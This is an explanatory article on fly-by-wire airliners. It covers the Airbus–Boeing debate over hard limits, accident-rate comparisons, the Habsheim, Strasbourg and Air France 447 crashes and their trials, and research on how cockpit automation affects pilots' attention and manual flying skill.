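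The best argument for hard limits is that in a downburst, a pilot who knows that full back stick cannot stall or overstress the aircraft can use it at once and concentrate on where the aircraft is going. The idea came partly from fighters, as some of the Airbus team had flown the Mirage 2000 or similar aircraft, on which a pilot in combat could push the controls to their stops without worrying about the airframe. Etienne Tarnowski, who introduced airline pilots to the A320, used to point out that nobody complains about losing control to a yaw damper, which works the rudder automatically.

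Boeing's case is based on emergencies that the designers did not foresee. Regulations require an airliner's structure to carry its limit load without permanent damage and one and a half times that load without breaking. An aircraft with a limit of 2.5 g must therefore withstand 3.75 g without breaking. An airliner diving at 30 degrees and 350 knots loses about 970 feet in a pull-out at 2.5 g, but only about 530 feet at 3.75 g. Near the ground, damaging the aircraft is better than crashing. In a similar case in February 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747 rolled over and dived some 30,000 feet towards the Pacific. The crew recovered at about 5 g, which damaged the tail, and landed in San Francisco.

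Airbus's supporters can cite the same accident, because an A320 in normal law would not have rolled past 67 degrees. The question is therefore whether pilots more often need to exceed a limit or exceed it by mistake, and accidents of the second kind are much easier to find. Hard limits also depend on accurate sensors, since computers acting on a false angle of attack would push the nose down against the pilot's wishes. Airbus therefore requires independent sources to agree, whereas a pilot with Boeing's system can pull harder.

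Airbus and Boeing also disagreed about the controls. Boeing kept the control wheel and column, with artificial feel. The two pilots' columns move together, so each can see and feel what the other is doing. The A320's two sidesticks move independently, and the computers add their inputs unless one pilot presses a button to take priority. Boeing's pilots also still trim, but they are setting the speed at which the column needs no force.

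Some airline pilots were hostile to the A320 at first. The French pilots' union, the Syndicat National des Pilotes de Ligne, was already fighting its two-person cockpit. After an early crash in 1988, the union alleged a conspiracy to destroy data that would have proved the flight-control system flawed. FlightGlobal judges that history has proved the union wrong.

The more useful criticism came from pilots who liked the aircraft. In September 1993 a Lufthansa A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain, fast and with a tailwind. The pilot selected reverse thrust and the spoilers, which push the aircraft's weight onto its wheels, but the computers blocked both until sensors indicated that the aircraft was on the ground. The wings were still producing lift, so the landing-gear switches did not close, and the wheels were sliding on water instead of spinning. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway,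 and two people died.

Oliver Will, a Lufthansa A320 pilot from the German pilots' union, called the aircraft beautiful, comfortable and safe, and said he had never seen another go through windshear like it, but asked, "but why build in so many traps?" His union accepted that the spoiler logic was one factor among many and that a new aircraft always involves some learning. The logic was separate from the envelope protection but had the same weakness as any hard limit, since the pilot understood the situation and could not overrule the computers.

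Pilots apparently did not find the controls themselves difficult to learn. According to Tarnowski, most trainees' questions were about the autopilot modes and the flight management system, which pilots of the newer conventional airliners had to learn too. Fernando Alonso, later Airbus's head of flight testing, thought the company had explained fly-by-wire badly by starting with the engineering, when it should have told pilots to fly as they always had and "just forget about trimming".

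### Accident rates by generation

Airbus publishes a yearly comparison of four generations of jet airliners. The latest edition, *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents 1958–2025* (2026), gives ten-year average accident rates per million flights. A hull loss is an accident that destroys the aircraft or leaves it too expensive to repair.

| Generation | Examples | Ten years ending | Fatal accidents | Hull losses |
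|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: early jets | Trident, VC10, Boeing 707 | about 1981 | 2.45 | 4.48 |
| 2: better autopilots and autothrottles | Boeing 727, early 737 and 747, A300 | late 2000s | 1.11 | 3.24 |
| 3: electronic displays and flight management systems | A310, Boeing 757 and 767, later 737s | 2025 | 0.14 | 0.44 |
| 4: fly-by-wire | A320, A330, Boeing 777 and 787 | 2025 | 0.04 | 0.10 |

The rates for the first two generations come from earlier decades, when air traffic control, airports and training were also worse, so they are a poor measure of how safe the aircraft were. The third and fourth generations flew in the same ten years, so comparing them is fairer. On these figures, a fly-by-wire aircraft is about a third as likely to have a fatal accident as one of the generation before it.

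If the fourth generation made about 150 million flights in the decade, a rate of 0.04 per million means around six fatal accidents, compared with about 20 for the third generation over a similar number of flights. That difference is too large to be luck, but a single crash noticeably changes the lower rate. Airbus's figure excludes the crash of a Boeing 787 at Ahmedabad in June 2025, which killed 260 people, because investigators had not yet determined the cause. Including it would raise the rate to nearly 0.05.

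Airbus also has an interest in the result, since its own aircraft made 79 per cent of the fourth generation's flights in 2025. The International Air Transport Association (IATA), which represents airlines, counts accidents independently but does not divide its overall figures by generation. newmobility.news' *IATA Safety Report 2025* (2026) reports 51 accidents, eight of them fatal, in about 38.7 million flights. The rate of 0.21 fatal accidents per million flights is more than twice Airbus's 0.09 for the same year, partly because IATA includes Ahmedabad and propeller-driven airliners. Both counts show that flying is very safe, but only Airbus's supports the claim about generations.

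The evidence for fly-by-wire is strongest for loss of control in flight, which envelope protection is meant to prevent. In Airbus' *Accident Rates by Category & Generation*, the fourth generation of airliners has a 91 per cent lower rate of these fatal accidents than the third, and has had none in the last decade. But the fourth generation includes the 777 and 787, whose limits a pilot can override, so the figure does not resolve the argument between Airbus and Boeing over whether pilots should be able to do so.

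Other safety equipment arrived in the same years. Airbus credits the fall in collisions with high ground to navigation displays, flight management systems and terrain warnings, which became common on the third generation and are standard on the fourth. The fourth generation has also had no fatal collisions of this kind in the last decade, although its control laws receive no terrain data. Airbus also credits training, regulation and the airlines' attitude to safety. Newer aircraft tend to go to richer airlines, which are likely to do better on all three.

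Comparing individual types reduces the difference further. The third generation ranges from the MD-80 of 1980 to the latest 737s. The 737 Next Generation, which entered service in the late 1990s with mechanical controls and modern displays, has had a fatal accident rate close to that of the A320 family.

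## Three accidents of fly-by-wire airliners: Habsheim, Strasbourg and Air France 447

The low accident rates of fly-by-wire airliners come from recent years. Airlines lost four A320s between June 1988 and September 1993. In February 1990 one came in too low and too slowly at Bangalore in India and hit the ground short of the runway, killing 92 people. The last was lost in a landing accident at Warsaw in 1993. The other two accidents, at Habsheim and near Strasbourg, led to long disputes about whether the pilots or the aircraft were to blame, as did the loss of an Airbus A330, a larger fly-by-wire airliner, over the Atlantic in 2009. Investigators did not find that the flight-control computers had failed in any of these three accidents.

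### A display flight at Habsheim

Air France took delivery of the A320 two days before the accident. On 26 June 1988 the aircraft was to carry 130 passengers on a sightseeing trip for a flying club and pass over the club's air show at Habsheim, a small airfield in eastern France, on the way. The captain, Michel Asseline, ran the airline's A320 training. His first officer, Pierre Mazières, was also a captain, and neither man had flown a display before.

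The French accident investigation bureau has the same initials, BEA, as the British airline that flew the Trident. According to the BEA's *Final report concerning the accident which occurred on June 26th 1988* (1988), Asseline explained his plan while the aircraft taxied out. He would fly past at 100 feet with the wheels and flaps down, letting the speed fall until the aircraft reached its maximum angle of attack. Mazières would adjust the engines to hold the height, then apply full power on Asseline's signal. Asseline would switch off alpha floor, the function that automatically applies full power at a high angle of attack, because it would interrupt the manoeuvre. He told Mazières that he had done this twenty times. The investigators thought he probably had, but at greater heights and with the engines already well above idle.

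The crew first saw their flight file that morning, and it did not specify a height or a runway for the flypast. Air France's internal rule allowed flypasts at 100 feet, although French regulations required at least 170. The pilots did not know the airfield, found it late, and began their descent only 5.5 nautical miles away, with the engines at idle to lose height and speed in time. When Asseline saw the crowd, he chose a grass strip beside it. The strip was 640 metres long, and a forest with trees about 12 metres (40 feet) high began 60 metres beyond its end. At 120 knots, an aircraft covers those 700 metres in 11 seconds.

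| Seconds before the trees (approximate) | Height (feet) | Speed (knots) | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 100 | 151 | The aircraft passes its planned height, still descending |
| 13 | 40 | 132 | Asseline starts to level off |
| 7 | 32 | 123 | The engines are still idling |
| 5 | 32 | 122 | Asseline pushes the throttles fully forward |
| 4 | 32 | about 120 | The angle of attack passes 14.5 degrees and the protection takes over |
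| 1 | 24 | 112 | The stick is fully back and the engine fans are at 67 per cent speed |
| 0 | 34 | 114 | The fans reach 83 per cent and the tail touches the trees |

The aircraft sank into the forest and caught fire. Of the 136 people aboard, 133 escaped. The three who died were a disabled boy who remained in his seat, a girl who could not open her seat belt, and a woman who had reached the door but apparently turned back to help the girl.

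### Asseline's case against the aircraft

Asseline and Mazières first said that the engines had not delivered thrust. But the fuel flow and engine speed stored by the flight data recorder, the sound of the fans picked up by the cockpit microphone, and a spectator's film with sound all show the engines speeding up as soon as Asseline moved the throttles. They took four seconds to go from 29 to 67 per cent fan speed and one more to reach 83 per cent. The certification rules allowed eight seconds to reach the thrust needed for a climb, but Asseline had left himself five seconds.

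His impression was understandable, because members of the commission felt the same lack of response when they repeated the manoeuvre in test flights. Pilots had also reported slow engine acceleration on other A320s at low altitude, but the investigators found that this happened only at much higher speeds, around 250 knots.

Asseline later argued that the computers had limited his commands and stopped the aircraft from climbing, and that the investigators had set out to hide this. The BEA said that during the inquiry the crew had never questioned how the flight controls worked.

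The data support a narrow version of Asseline's claim. For the last four seconds the stick set the angle of attack, up to a limit of 17.5 degrees. The aircraft reached only about 15, so the wing could still have produced a little more lift when the tail hit the trees. But Asseline had pulled the stick back gradually and had it at the stop only for the last second or two. The commission calculated that a quicker or earlier pull would have taken the angle past 15 degrees. It would also have added drag, and unless he had also added power earlier, the aircraft would still have struck the trees. A pilot in a conventional airliner could have pulled beyond the limit, but at that speed he would have risked a stall with no height to recover.

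The suspicion of a cover-up had some basis. The French state owned Air France and the French partner in Airbus, and its transport minister appointed the commission. The laboratory that read the flight recorder also misread eight seconds of data, starting about 17 seconds before the end of the recording. The commission blamed dust or a fold in the tape, and later readings recovered all the data. The best evidence against a cover-up is the spectator's film, because its soundtrack agrees with the recorders and neither the state nor the manufacturer made it.

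The BEA attributed the accident to the combination of a height below the treetops, a low and falling speed, idling engines and late application of power. It added that the A320's new features might have made the captain overconfident. The commission recommended that training cover the performance limits that remain despite the protections, that display flights carry no passengers, and that crews inspect the site beforehand. It found one programming error in the aircraft, which had stopped the emergency cabin lights from coming on.

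In 1997 a French court convicted Asseline of involuntary manslaughter, along with Mazières, two Air France officials and the president of the flying club. Asseline appealed and lost.

### Strasbourg and the number 33

On the evening of 20 January 1992, the crew of an A320 flying from Lyon to Strasbourg for the French domestic airline Air Inter unintentionally flew too low and hit a mountain near Mont Sainte-Odile, 10.5 nautical miles short of the runway. The crash killed 87 of the 96 people aboard. The autopilot was still engaged when the aircraft struck the trees.

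The pilots had planned to use the ILS for one end of the runway and then circle to land at the other, into the wind. The controller warned that three departing aircraft might delay them. The captain decided instead to approach that other end directly, using a radio beacon that gives bearing and distance but no glide path, so the pilots had to set the autopilot's descent themselves.

The pilots could use the same knob to set either an angle of descent or a rate of descent in hundreds of feet per minute. A button switched the whole autopilot panel between two pairs of references, one that included the angle and one that included the rate. A pilot who wanted a 3.3-degree slope dialled 3.3 with the angle selected, but with the rate selected, the digits 33 meant 3,300 feet per minute.

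The aircraft was moving at about 170 knots over the ground, or 17,200 feet per minute. A slope of 3.3 degrees at that speed needs a descent rate of:

17,200 × tan 3.3° = about 990 feet per minute

Descending at 3,300 feet per minute gives a slope of about 11 degrees, the angle at which the aircraft hit the mountain, according to the French Ministry of Transport and Tourism's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993).

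The crew had 58 seconds between leaving 5,000 feet and the impact. They spent most of that time on their sideways position, because they had turned too tightly and were left of the approach line. The co-pilot repeatedly told the captain how far they were from the line. The vertical speed indicator was at the end of its scale and had turned amber, but neither pilot mentioned it. With 28 seconds left the captain noticed that the speed was too high, an effect of the steep descent, and extended the airbrakes without finding the cause. Twelve seconds later he remarked that they would have to watch that the aircraft did not descend. The co-pilot then reported that they were reaching the approach line, and they went back to discussing their sideways position. An automatic voice announced 200 feet one second before the impact.

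Envelope protection could not have helped, because the aircraft was flying below its speed limit, with its nose only about 7 degrees down.

### How certain the explanation is

The commission was sure that the autopilot had held a steady 3,300 feet per minute and almost sure that the panel was set to descent rate, but it could not prove why. It judged two explanations "quite probable". The captain may have believed he had selected the angle when he had actually forgotten to press the button, or had pressed a similar one that switched the altitude units from feet to metres. Or he may have known the panel was set to descent rate and dialled the number from his briefing without thinking about its units. He had calculated the 3.3-degree slope aloud a few minutes earlier.

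The remaining possibility was a fault in the panel, which the commission considered not very probable. The mode button might not have worked, or the panel might have sent the autopilot a different number from the one on display. Eight months after the accident, a faulty memory chip in the panel of another Air Inter A320 corrupted selected values.

Judging by frequency alone, human error is the more likely explanation. From incident reports, the commission estimated that about once in 100,000 flying hours a crew selected the wrong reference and failed to notice for some time. It knew of only one panel that had corrupted a value in 1.4 million hours of A320 flying, which makes the human error roughly 14 times as common.

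The figure of 3,300 is also evidence against a corrupted number. A fault of that kind could have produced any of dozens of values, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if it had produced exactly the digits the captain had briefed. The figure does not count against a failed mode button, because a captain who pressed one and dialled 3.3 would also have got 3,300 feet per minute.

The commission considered that the design of the controls for the autopilot's vertical modes could also have contributed to the accident, according to an extract from its conclusions in Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Airbus A320-111 F-GGED, Monday 20 January 1992*. Airbus later changed the display to show the descent rate with four digits, so that 3,300 feet per minute no longer looked like 3.3 degrees. Air Inter had not fitted its A320s with a ground proximity warning system, which sounds an alarm when an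 aircraft closes on terrain too fast. The commission also made recommendations about these systems.

The criminal trial over the Strasbourg crash ran from 2 May to 27 June 2006 (Steinlé-Feuerbach, 2007, *Le point de vue des victimes*). That November, the court in Colmar cleared all six defendants but held Airbus and Air France, which had absorbed Air Inter, liable in civil law, according to a *Le Monde* article translated on a pilots' forum (*Mont St Odile crash latest news*).

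### Air France 447

On 31 May 2009 an Air France A330 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris with 228 people aboard. It crashed in the Atlantic early the next morning, and nobody survived. Searchers took nearly two years to recover the flight recorders from the sea floor, about 4,000 metres down. According to the BEA's *Safety Investigation into the accident on 1 June 2009* (2011), the evidence available before then had offered no hope of a complete explanation.

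An airliner measures its airspeed with pitot probes, small forward-facing tubes that sense the pressure of the oncoming air. Four hours into the flight, near a line of storms, ice crystals probably blocked the A330's three probes. Carrying three protects against independent faults, but these were all the same type and met the same ice, so the redundancy did not help.

The computers could not determine which speed was right, so, as designed, they disconnected the autopilot and changed from normal law to alternate law, which has no stall protection. The pilots then had to fly by hand, at night and at high altitude, with the same bad information. The captain had left eight minutes earlier to rest, leaving two co-pilots at the controls. This account follows the BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012).

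| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | The autopilot disconnects, then the automatic thrust. The pilot flying pulls the nose up, and the stall warning sounds briefly |
| 2:10:51 | The stall warning starts again and continues for 54 seconds. The pilot flying selects full power and keeps pulling |
| About 2:11:10 | The aircraft reaches about 38,000 feet, 3,000 above its cruising height, and begins to fall |
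| About 2:11:42 | The captain returns. The warning stops |
| About 2:12:17 | The pilot flying pushes the nose down. The warning starts again |
| 2:14:28 | The aircraft hits the sea |

The false speed readings lasted less than a minute. The climb did the lasting damage, because it used up the speed that kept the aircraft flying. The A330 was cruising at about 475 knots through the air, or 800 feet per second. If it traded speed for 3,000 feet of height and lost nothing to drag, its speed at the top would be:

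√(800² − 2 × 32.2 × 3,000) = 670 feet per second, or about 397 knots

Without drag, Air France 447's climb to 38,000 feet would have reduced its indicated airspeed from about 275 knots to about 210, partly because the air is thinner there. Drag slowed it further, and the recorded speed near the top was 185 knots, too slow for the wings to support the aircraft at that height.

The computers went on trimming the tailplane in alternate law, moving it from 3 to 13 degrees nose-up as the speed fell, without any action by the pilots. On an airliner with conventional controls, a pilot would have had to pull harder and harder, or trim deliberately, to raise the nose that far.

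The stall warning was misleading too. It depended on the angle-of-attack sensors, whose readings the computers rejected when the measured airspeed fell below 60 knots. By the time the captain returned, the aircraft was falling so steeply that the probes measured almost no forward speed, and the warning stopped although the stall was getting worse. When the pilot flying correctly pushed the nose down, the measured speed rose enough for the computers to accept the readings again, and the warning came back. A pilot relying on the warning would have concluded that pushing the nose down was a mistake.

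None of the pilots mentioned the stall warning. The pilot flying seems at one point to have mistakenly thought the aircraft was going too fast, which would also lead a pilot to raise the nose. His colleague briefly took control with the priority button on his sidestick, and the pilot flying took it back without saying so. The sticks are not linked, so the captain, standing behind them, could not easily see that one pilot was pulling back.

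At the end the aircraft was moving forward at 107 knots and falling at 10,912 feet per minute (108 knots). It was descending at 45 degrees with its nose 16 degrees above the horizon. If the air was still, the wings met it at about 61 degrees, several times the stalling angle.

The BEA listed a chain of causes: inconsistent speed readings, control inputs that destabilised the flight path, the crew's failure to connect the loss of speed readings with the procedure for it, and their failure to recognise the stall or do what would have ended it. It made 41 recommendations on subjects including training, simulators, cockpit design, certification and the rules for replacing a resting captain. Regulators changed the rules for speed probes, and airlines began training pilots to handle stalls and lost speed readings at high altitude.

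### Acquittal in 2023, conviction in 2026

The criminal case concerned what Air France and Airbus had known about the probes. According to an Associated Press investigation summarised by Newsday (2026), Airbus had known of problems with this type of probe since at least 2002. Prosecutors accused Airbus of failing to warn airlines urgently enough, and Air France of failing to train its crews to handle iced probes.

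Investigating judges dismissed the case in 2019, but it later went to trial. In April 2023 a Paris court acquitted Airbus and Air France. The court found some errors of "imprudence" but no indisputable causal link between them and the crash, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). The prosecutors had asked the court to drop the charges, but they appealed, and the second trial ran from September to December 2025.

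On 21 May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal found Air France and Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter. It held them "solely and entirely responsible" (quoted in Arab News, *French court finds Air France, Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter*, 2026) and fined each 225,000 euros. According to Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026), this was the legal maximum and about what either company earns in a few minutes.

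Both companies announced the same day that they would appeal to the Court of Cassation, France's highest court, which reviews points of law. Airbus (2026) argued that the judgment contradicted the 2019 dismissal and the 2023 acquittal. Lawyers expected the process to take years, and one representing the families did not rule out a third full trial. The convictions are not final while the appeals continue.

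### Pilot error or design

The pilots made serious mistakes in all three accidents, and the aircraft's design played some part in each. One way to weigh the two is to ask how likely another competent crew would have been to make the same mistakes in the same cockpit.

Few other pilots would have flown the Habsheim display as Asseline did. Air France crews had flown more than 20 display passes at 100 feet since 1987 without hitting anything. Asseline flew 70 feet lower than he had planned, towards trees he had not studied, with his engines idling. The airline's poor preparation explains part of this, and the A320's reputation may explain some of his confidence, but the controls gave him no false information about his height or engine power.

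The wrong selection at Strasbourg was a much more ordinary mistake. At the commission's rate of one in 100,000 hours, the A320 fleet would have had about 14 such errors by the end of 1992. To meet the target for an aircraft's systems, one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, crews would have to catch all but one in 10,000 of these errors in time. That would be hard, because the commission's estimate counts only errors that crews had already missed for a while. A different crew might well have noticed the descent rate within 58 seconds, but Airbus could make the confusion much less likely by adding two digits to a display, and eventually did.

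The BEA studied 13 earlier cases in which A330s and similar aircraft lost reliable speed readings in the cruise, and all of those crews kept control. Pulling the nose up and holding it there, as the Air France 447 crew did, was therefore unusual. But the records of the earlier flights gave no sign that the crews had carried out the first steps of the official procedure, which pilots were supposed to know by heart. If all 13 crews omitted those steps, the likelier fault is in the training or in the procedure itself. The silent stall warning and the self-trimming tailplane then made it harder for the Air France crew to discover their mistake.

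The French pilots' union welcomed the 2026 verdict, calling it "unacceptable" to blame the pilots alone. But the court held the companies "solely and entirely responsible", which is hard to reconcile with the flight recorder data if it refers to the physical cause of the crash, because the aircraft would not have stalled without the pilots' nose-up inputs. The phrase is easier to defend as a judgment about who could have prevented the accident beforehand, since the companies had years of reports about iced probes and the pilots had only seconds to work out what had happened.

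The BEA report differed less from the court's view than news reports suggested. They contrasted the two because the BEA report concentrated on the pilots, but most of its recommendations concerned organisations and equipment. By law, the bureau investigates to improve safety and does not assign blame, whereas a French court has to establish that a particular fault certainly caused the deaths.

Regulators have moved towards making designers responsible for anticipating pilots' mistakes. Since 2007 European rules for large airliners have required cockpit equipment to let a qualified crew detect and manage the errors they can reasonably be expected to make. The United States adopted a similar rule in 2013.

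## What automation did to pilots' attention and flying skill

The crew at Strasbourg misunderstood what their autopilot was doing, and the crew of Air France 447 suddenly had to fly by hand when theirs disconnected. Researchers had described both dangers by 1983, before the A320 or the A330 had flown.

### The warnings of 1980

By 1980, cheap microprocessors had made it possible to automate most of what pilots did. In the NASA paper *Flight-Deck Automation*, Wiener and Curry (1980) argued that designers should ask whether they ought to automate a task, since they nearly always could. Wiener and Curry thought cockpits might already have more automation than was best for safety.

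They acknowledged automation's benefits. After the US Congress required ground proximity warning systems in 1974, far fewer airliners flew into terrain, even though pilots hated the false alarms. They also expected fuel prices to push airlines towards more automation, regardless of psychologists' views. By one analysis, a large US airline could raise its profits by 23 per cent if it saved 3 per cent of its fuel.

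A Nord 262, a small twin-engined airliner, was climbing out of Los Angeles when an automatic device feathered its right propeller, turning the blades edge-on to the air as it would after an engine failure. The device was meant to stop crews from shutting down the wrong engine. The right engine was running normally, but a hose in the sensor had broken. The crew then shut down the left engine by mistake, and the aircraft came down in the Pacific.

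On a clear night in December 1972, the crew of an Eastern Air Lines TriStar near Miami were trying to find out why a landing-gear light had not come on. The autopilot disengaged without anyone noticing, and the aircraft began to sink slowly. A chime sounded to mark the loss of height, but the descent continued until the aircraft hit the ground. Wiener and Curry complained that autopilots failed so gently that a crew might not notice until the aircraft was far off its path.

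Accident investigators had not yet blamed a loss of flying skill in any report, but airline instructors were seeing it. Some copilots on the new wide-body jets were out of practice when they earned enough seniority to become captains of older, less automated aircraft. One training manager had doubled the en-route training time for copilots who had spent as little as eight or nine months on the TriStar. Many pilots were already switching off the autopilot on ordinary flights to stay in practice. Wiener and Curry did not know how fast manual skill faded or how much practice would preserve it.

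### Bainbridge's ironies

Three years later, *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) gave a general explanation of such problems. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about people running industrial plants, with a few examples from the cockpit. She described designers who think the human operator is unreliable and try to remove him. These designers make mistakes too, and they leave him whatever tasks they could not automate. In practice, the operator has to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

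Taking over from automation requires practised manual skill. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a novice overshoots and makes it swing back and forth around the target, like an undamped autopilot. Physical skill fades without use, especially the sense of how far and when to move a control, so an expert who has only monitored the automation for years may perform like a novice. He also has to take over when something has already gone wrong and the usual adjustments may not work.

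It also requires knowledge. People quickly recall what they use often, and they come to understand a system by acting on it and seeing what happens, which classroom lessons cannot replace. They also need a current picture of the situation. Plant operators used to come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build one, but an operator who must act at once has no time to do so.

Laboratory studies had shown that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can replace continuous watching, but someone must then notice when it fails. Having the operator write down readings does not help, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. If a plant uses a computer because it makes better decisions than a person, the operator cannot check those decisions as they happen.

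Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise in simulators if that was impractical, though simulators could not reproduce faults that nobody had foreseen. She also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, because a controller that keeps correcting for a growing fault hides it until it is beyond control. Her last irony was that the most reliable automation might need the greatest spending on training, since its operators would get the least practice.

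Bainbridge thought the problem could get worse with time. Most people monitoring automated plants in 1983 had once run them by hand and still had those skills, but she did not expect their successors to have them.

### Losing track of the mode

Airliner autopilots of the 1930s could do little more than hold an attitude and a heading. By 2004 a typical airliner had about 25 modes for thrust, sideways steering and vertical path, according to Boeing researchers quoted in AeroSafety World (2008). Some modes change without any action by the pilot. For example, an autopilot climbing to a selected height switches to holding that height when it gets there. The flight mode annunciator, a strip on the main display, shows the modes in use and briefly draws a green box around a new one. Boeing found that pilots missed 30 to 40 per cent of these changes.

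Airliners have two pilots partly so that one can catch what the other misses. If each pilot missed 35 per cent of the changes independently, both would miss about 12 per cent. Their lapses are probably not independent, though, because the same problem can distract both, as it did at Strasbourg.

Wiener (1989), in *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft*, reported a three-year study of Boeing 757 crews at two US airlines. The pilots were generally enthusiastic about the aircraft but had mixed feelings about how automation had affected their workload and errors. In *Human Factors of the High Technology Cockpit*, Wiener added that workload could go up or down, that pilots had less time to look outside near airports, and that training put too much emphasis on automation and too little on the basics. Hutchins (1999) put 15 of Wiener's 36 survey statements to pilots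 again, including some who flew other aircraft types, and got broadly similar answers. These surveys record pilots' opinions, so they may leave out mode changes that pilots missed without realizing it.

Nadine Sarter and David Woods, who studied how people work with machines, first collected pilots' accounts of being surprised by the flight management system. In an experiment published in 1994, they put 20 airline pilots through a flight in a Boeing 737-300 simulator. The pilots used the system well in routine situations but had trouble when something unusual happened and time was short. Most of the trouble came from not knowing which mode was active or not fully understanding how the modes fitted together. Sarter and Woods later surveyed A320 pilots, who reported similar surprises.

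FlightGlobal reported that the most common remark between pilots in the new cockpits was said to be "what's it doing now?" Eddie Racca, who managed Airbus's human-factors group, said instructors were finding that pilots did not realise how important the mode annunciator was.

In 1994 a China Airlines Airbus A300-600 crashed at Nagoya, Japan, after the pilot tried to overpower the autopilot. The accident led the FAA to review how crews worked with automated cockpits, and the agency published the review in 1996. The journalist Learmount reported that it criticized how pilots were trained for highly automated cockpits. The review's co-chair, Kathy Abbott of NASA, said most pilots learned to handle the automation on the job and needed about a year of airline flying to become competent.

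### Trusting automation that has failed

Pilots can also rely too much on automation even when they know exactly which mode is active. In 1998 Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and colleagues reported a simulator experiment with 25 airline pilots. Some automatic functions failed without warning, and the pilots missed about half of these failures, although other instruments showed them. The simulator also displayed a false engine-fire message, and the pilots shut the engine down even though its other readings stayed normal.

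That experiment had no comparison group, so it does not prove that automation caused the missed failures. A later experiment compared students who monitored a simple flight task using an automated aid, which occasionally failed to report an event, with students who did the same task using gauges alone. The students with the aid caught about six in ten of the events it missed, while those without it caught nearly all of them. However, students are not pilots, and the task was much simpler than flying.

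Wiener and Curry had suggested that when equipment fails often, operators expect failures and get good at dealing with them, and that when it almost never fails, they seldom need to detect anything. They thought equipment of intermediate reliability might be the most dangerous, because it works well enough for operators to trust it but still fails often enough to make that trust misplaced.

But obeying a warning is usually sensible. At Denver in the 1970s, a stall warning went off in a Texas International DC-9 just as it reached take-off speed, about 150 knots. The airspeed was normal and both pilots had experienced false stall warnings before, but they had only a fraction of a second to decide and could not be sure this one was false. They abandoned the take-off and ran off the end of the runway, injuring some passengers. Continuing could have been far worse if the warning had been real.

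Airlines have tried to reduce over-reliance on automation with procedures. Bhana (2010), in *By the Book*, surveyed about 4.5 per cent of the pilots at one US airline on habits such as becoming distracted while the autopilot is flying. He concluded that good written guidance makes pilots less complacent. In another of Wiener and Curry's cases, however, company procedure required the crew to act on the ground proximity warning. It went off three times on one approach, and the captain still landed, 61 knots too fast.

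### Hands

Pilots usually discover that they are out of practice when they switch off some of the automation. *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners* (Ebbatson, 2009), a doctoral thesis at Cranfield University, opens with an Airbus A321 arriving at East Midlands airport in England. The crew decided to fly the approach by hand but kept using the flight director, a display that shows the pilot which way to steer. They had forgotten to select its approach mode, so it gave them no cue to descend. When they noticed that they were slightly high, they switched it off too. The pilot could not settle the aircraft on the radio beams of the instrument landing system, the speed fell, and the tail struck the runway. British investigators judged that his manual flying was inadequate.

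In an early study, *The Introduction of New Cockpit Technology*, Curry (1985) drew on more than 100 questionnaires from Boeing 767 pilots at three airlines and found no sign that they had lost skill. The pilots flew by hand regularly to stay sharp. But the 767 had been in service for less than three years, and its pilots had spent most of their careers on older aircraft, so they resembled Bainbridge's former manual operators.

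For *Diminishing Skills?* (2010), Gillen asked 30 airline pilots to fly five basic manoeuvres on instruments without automation. Their performance fell below the standard for the US airline licence, and they had rated their skills higher than their flying justified.

Ebbatson tested 66 Boeing 737 pilots from one airline just after they had passed a routine licence check. In the simulator, they flew an ILS approach with one engine shut down and without autopilot, flight director or autothrottle. The crosswind shifted as they descended, and cloud hid the runway, so they had to climb away. An examiner judged that 78 per cent flew to the standard the airline wanted and that 22 per cent were weaker but tolerable. A second examiner watched 16 of the flights and disagreed about only one.

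Total flying hours made no measurable difference, but recent practice did. The pilots had hand-flown an average of three long approaches in the previous month, and those who had done more kept a steadier speed on the test approach. The correlation was 0.44, which means recent practice accounted for about a fifth of the variation in speed control between pilots.

Ebbatson compared practice with about 74 measures of flying, so chance alone would have produced around four statistically significant results. He found 12 for recent practice. Time on older, less automated types, which for some pilots included Tridents and Boeing 707s, produced six, none of which concerned how accurately the aircraft kept to its path. These results support Bainbridge's claim that skill fades with disuse, but weaken her suggestion that former manual operators would be much safer than their successors. The link with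 recent practice may also arise because pilots who fly well by hand choose to do it more often.

Long-haul pilots get the least practice. *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, 2014) compared 27 long-haul captains in an Airbus A340 simulator with 30 short-haul first officers in an A320 simulator. The airline rostered nearly all of them, which avoided the usual bias toward confident volunteers. The captains had made an average of 3.4 landings in the previous 30 days, and the first officers 16.6. If the captains took over at 1,000 feet, each landing would have given them about 80 seconds of hand flying, for a total of less than five minutes in the month.

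Pilots failed the licence standard if they strayed more than one dot from either ILS beam. One dot on the vertical scale is about 0.35 degrees, or 23 feet when the aircraft is 200 feet up. Seven of the 27 captains failed, and two of the 30 first officers. With groups this small, captains would do worse by that much by chance about one time in 20. The average deviations are stronger evidence, since the captains' errors on both beams were more than twice as large as the first officers'.

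The captains were also 20 years older on average and flew an aircraft about four times as heavy. Their recent simulator sessions had concentrated on decision-making, while the first officers had practised hand flying. Haslbeck and Hoermann's *Flying the Needles* (2016) addressed part of this problem by testing 126 randomly selected pilots in four groups, captains and first officers from long-haul and short-haul fleets. Fleet predicted accuracy better than any other factor examined, and recent practice mattered significantly more than total hours or time since flight school. The two fleets still flew different aircraft, but seniority cannot explain the difference in accuracy between them.

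### Thinking

Flying by hand also means knowing where the aircraft is, what comes next and whether the instruments are right. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested both these skills and hand control in sixteen volunteer Boeing 747-400 pilots from US airlines, who averaged about 17,800 flying hours. The pilots spent about five hours in a NASA simulator.

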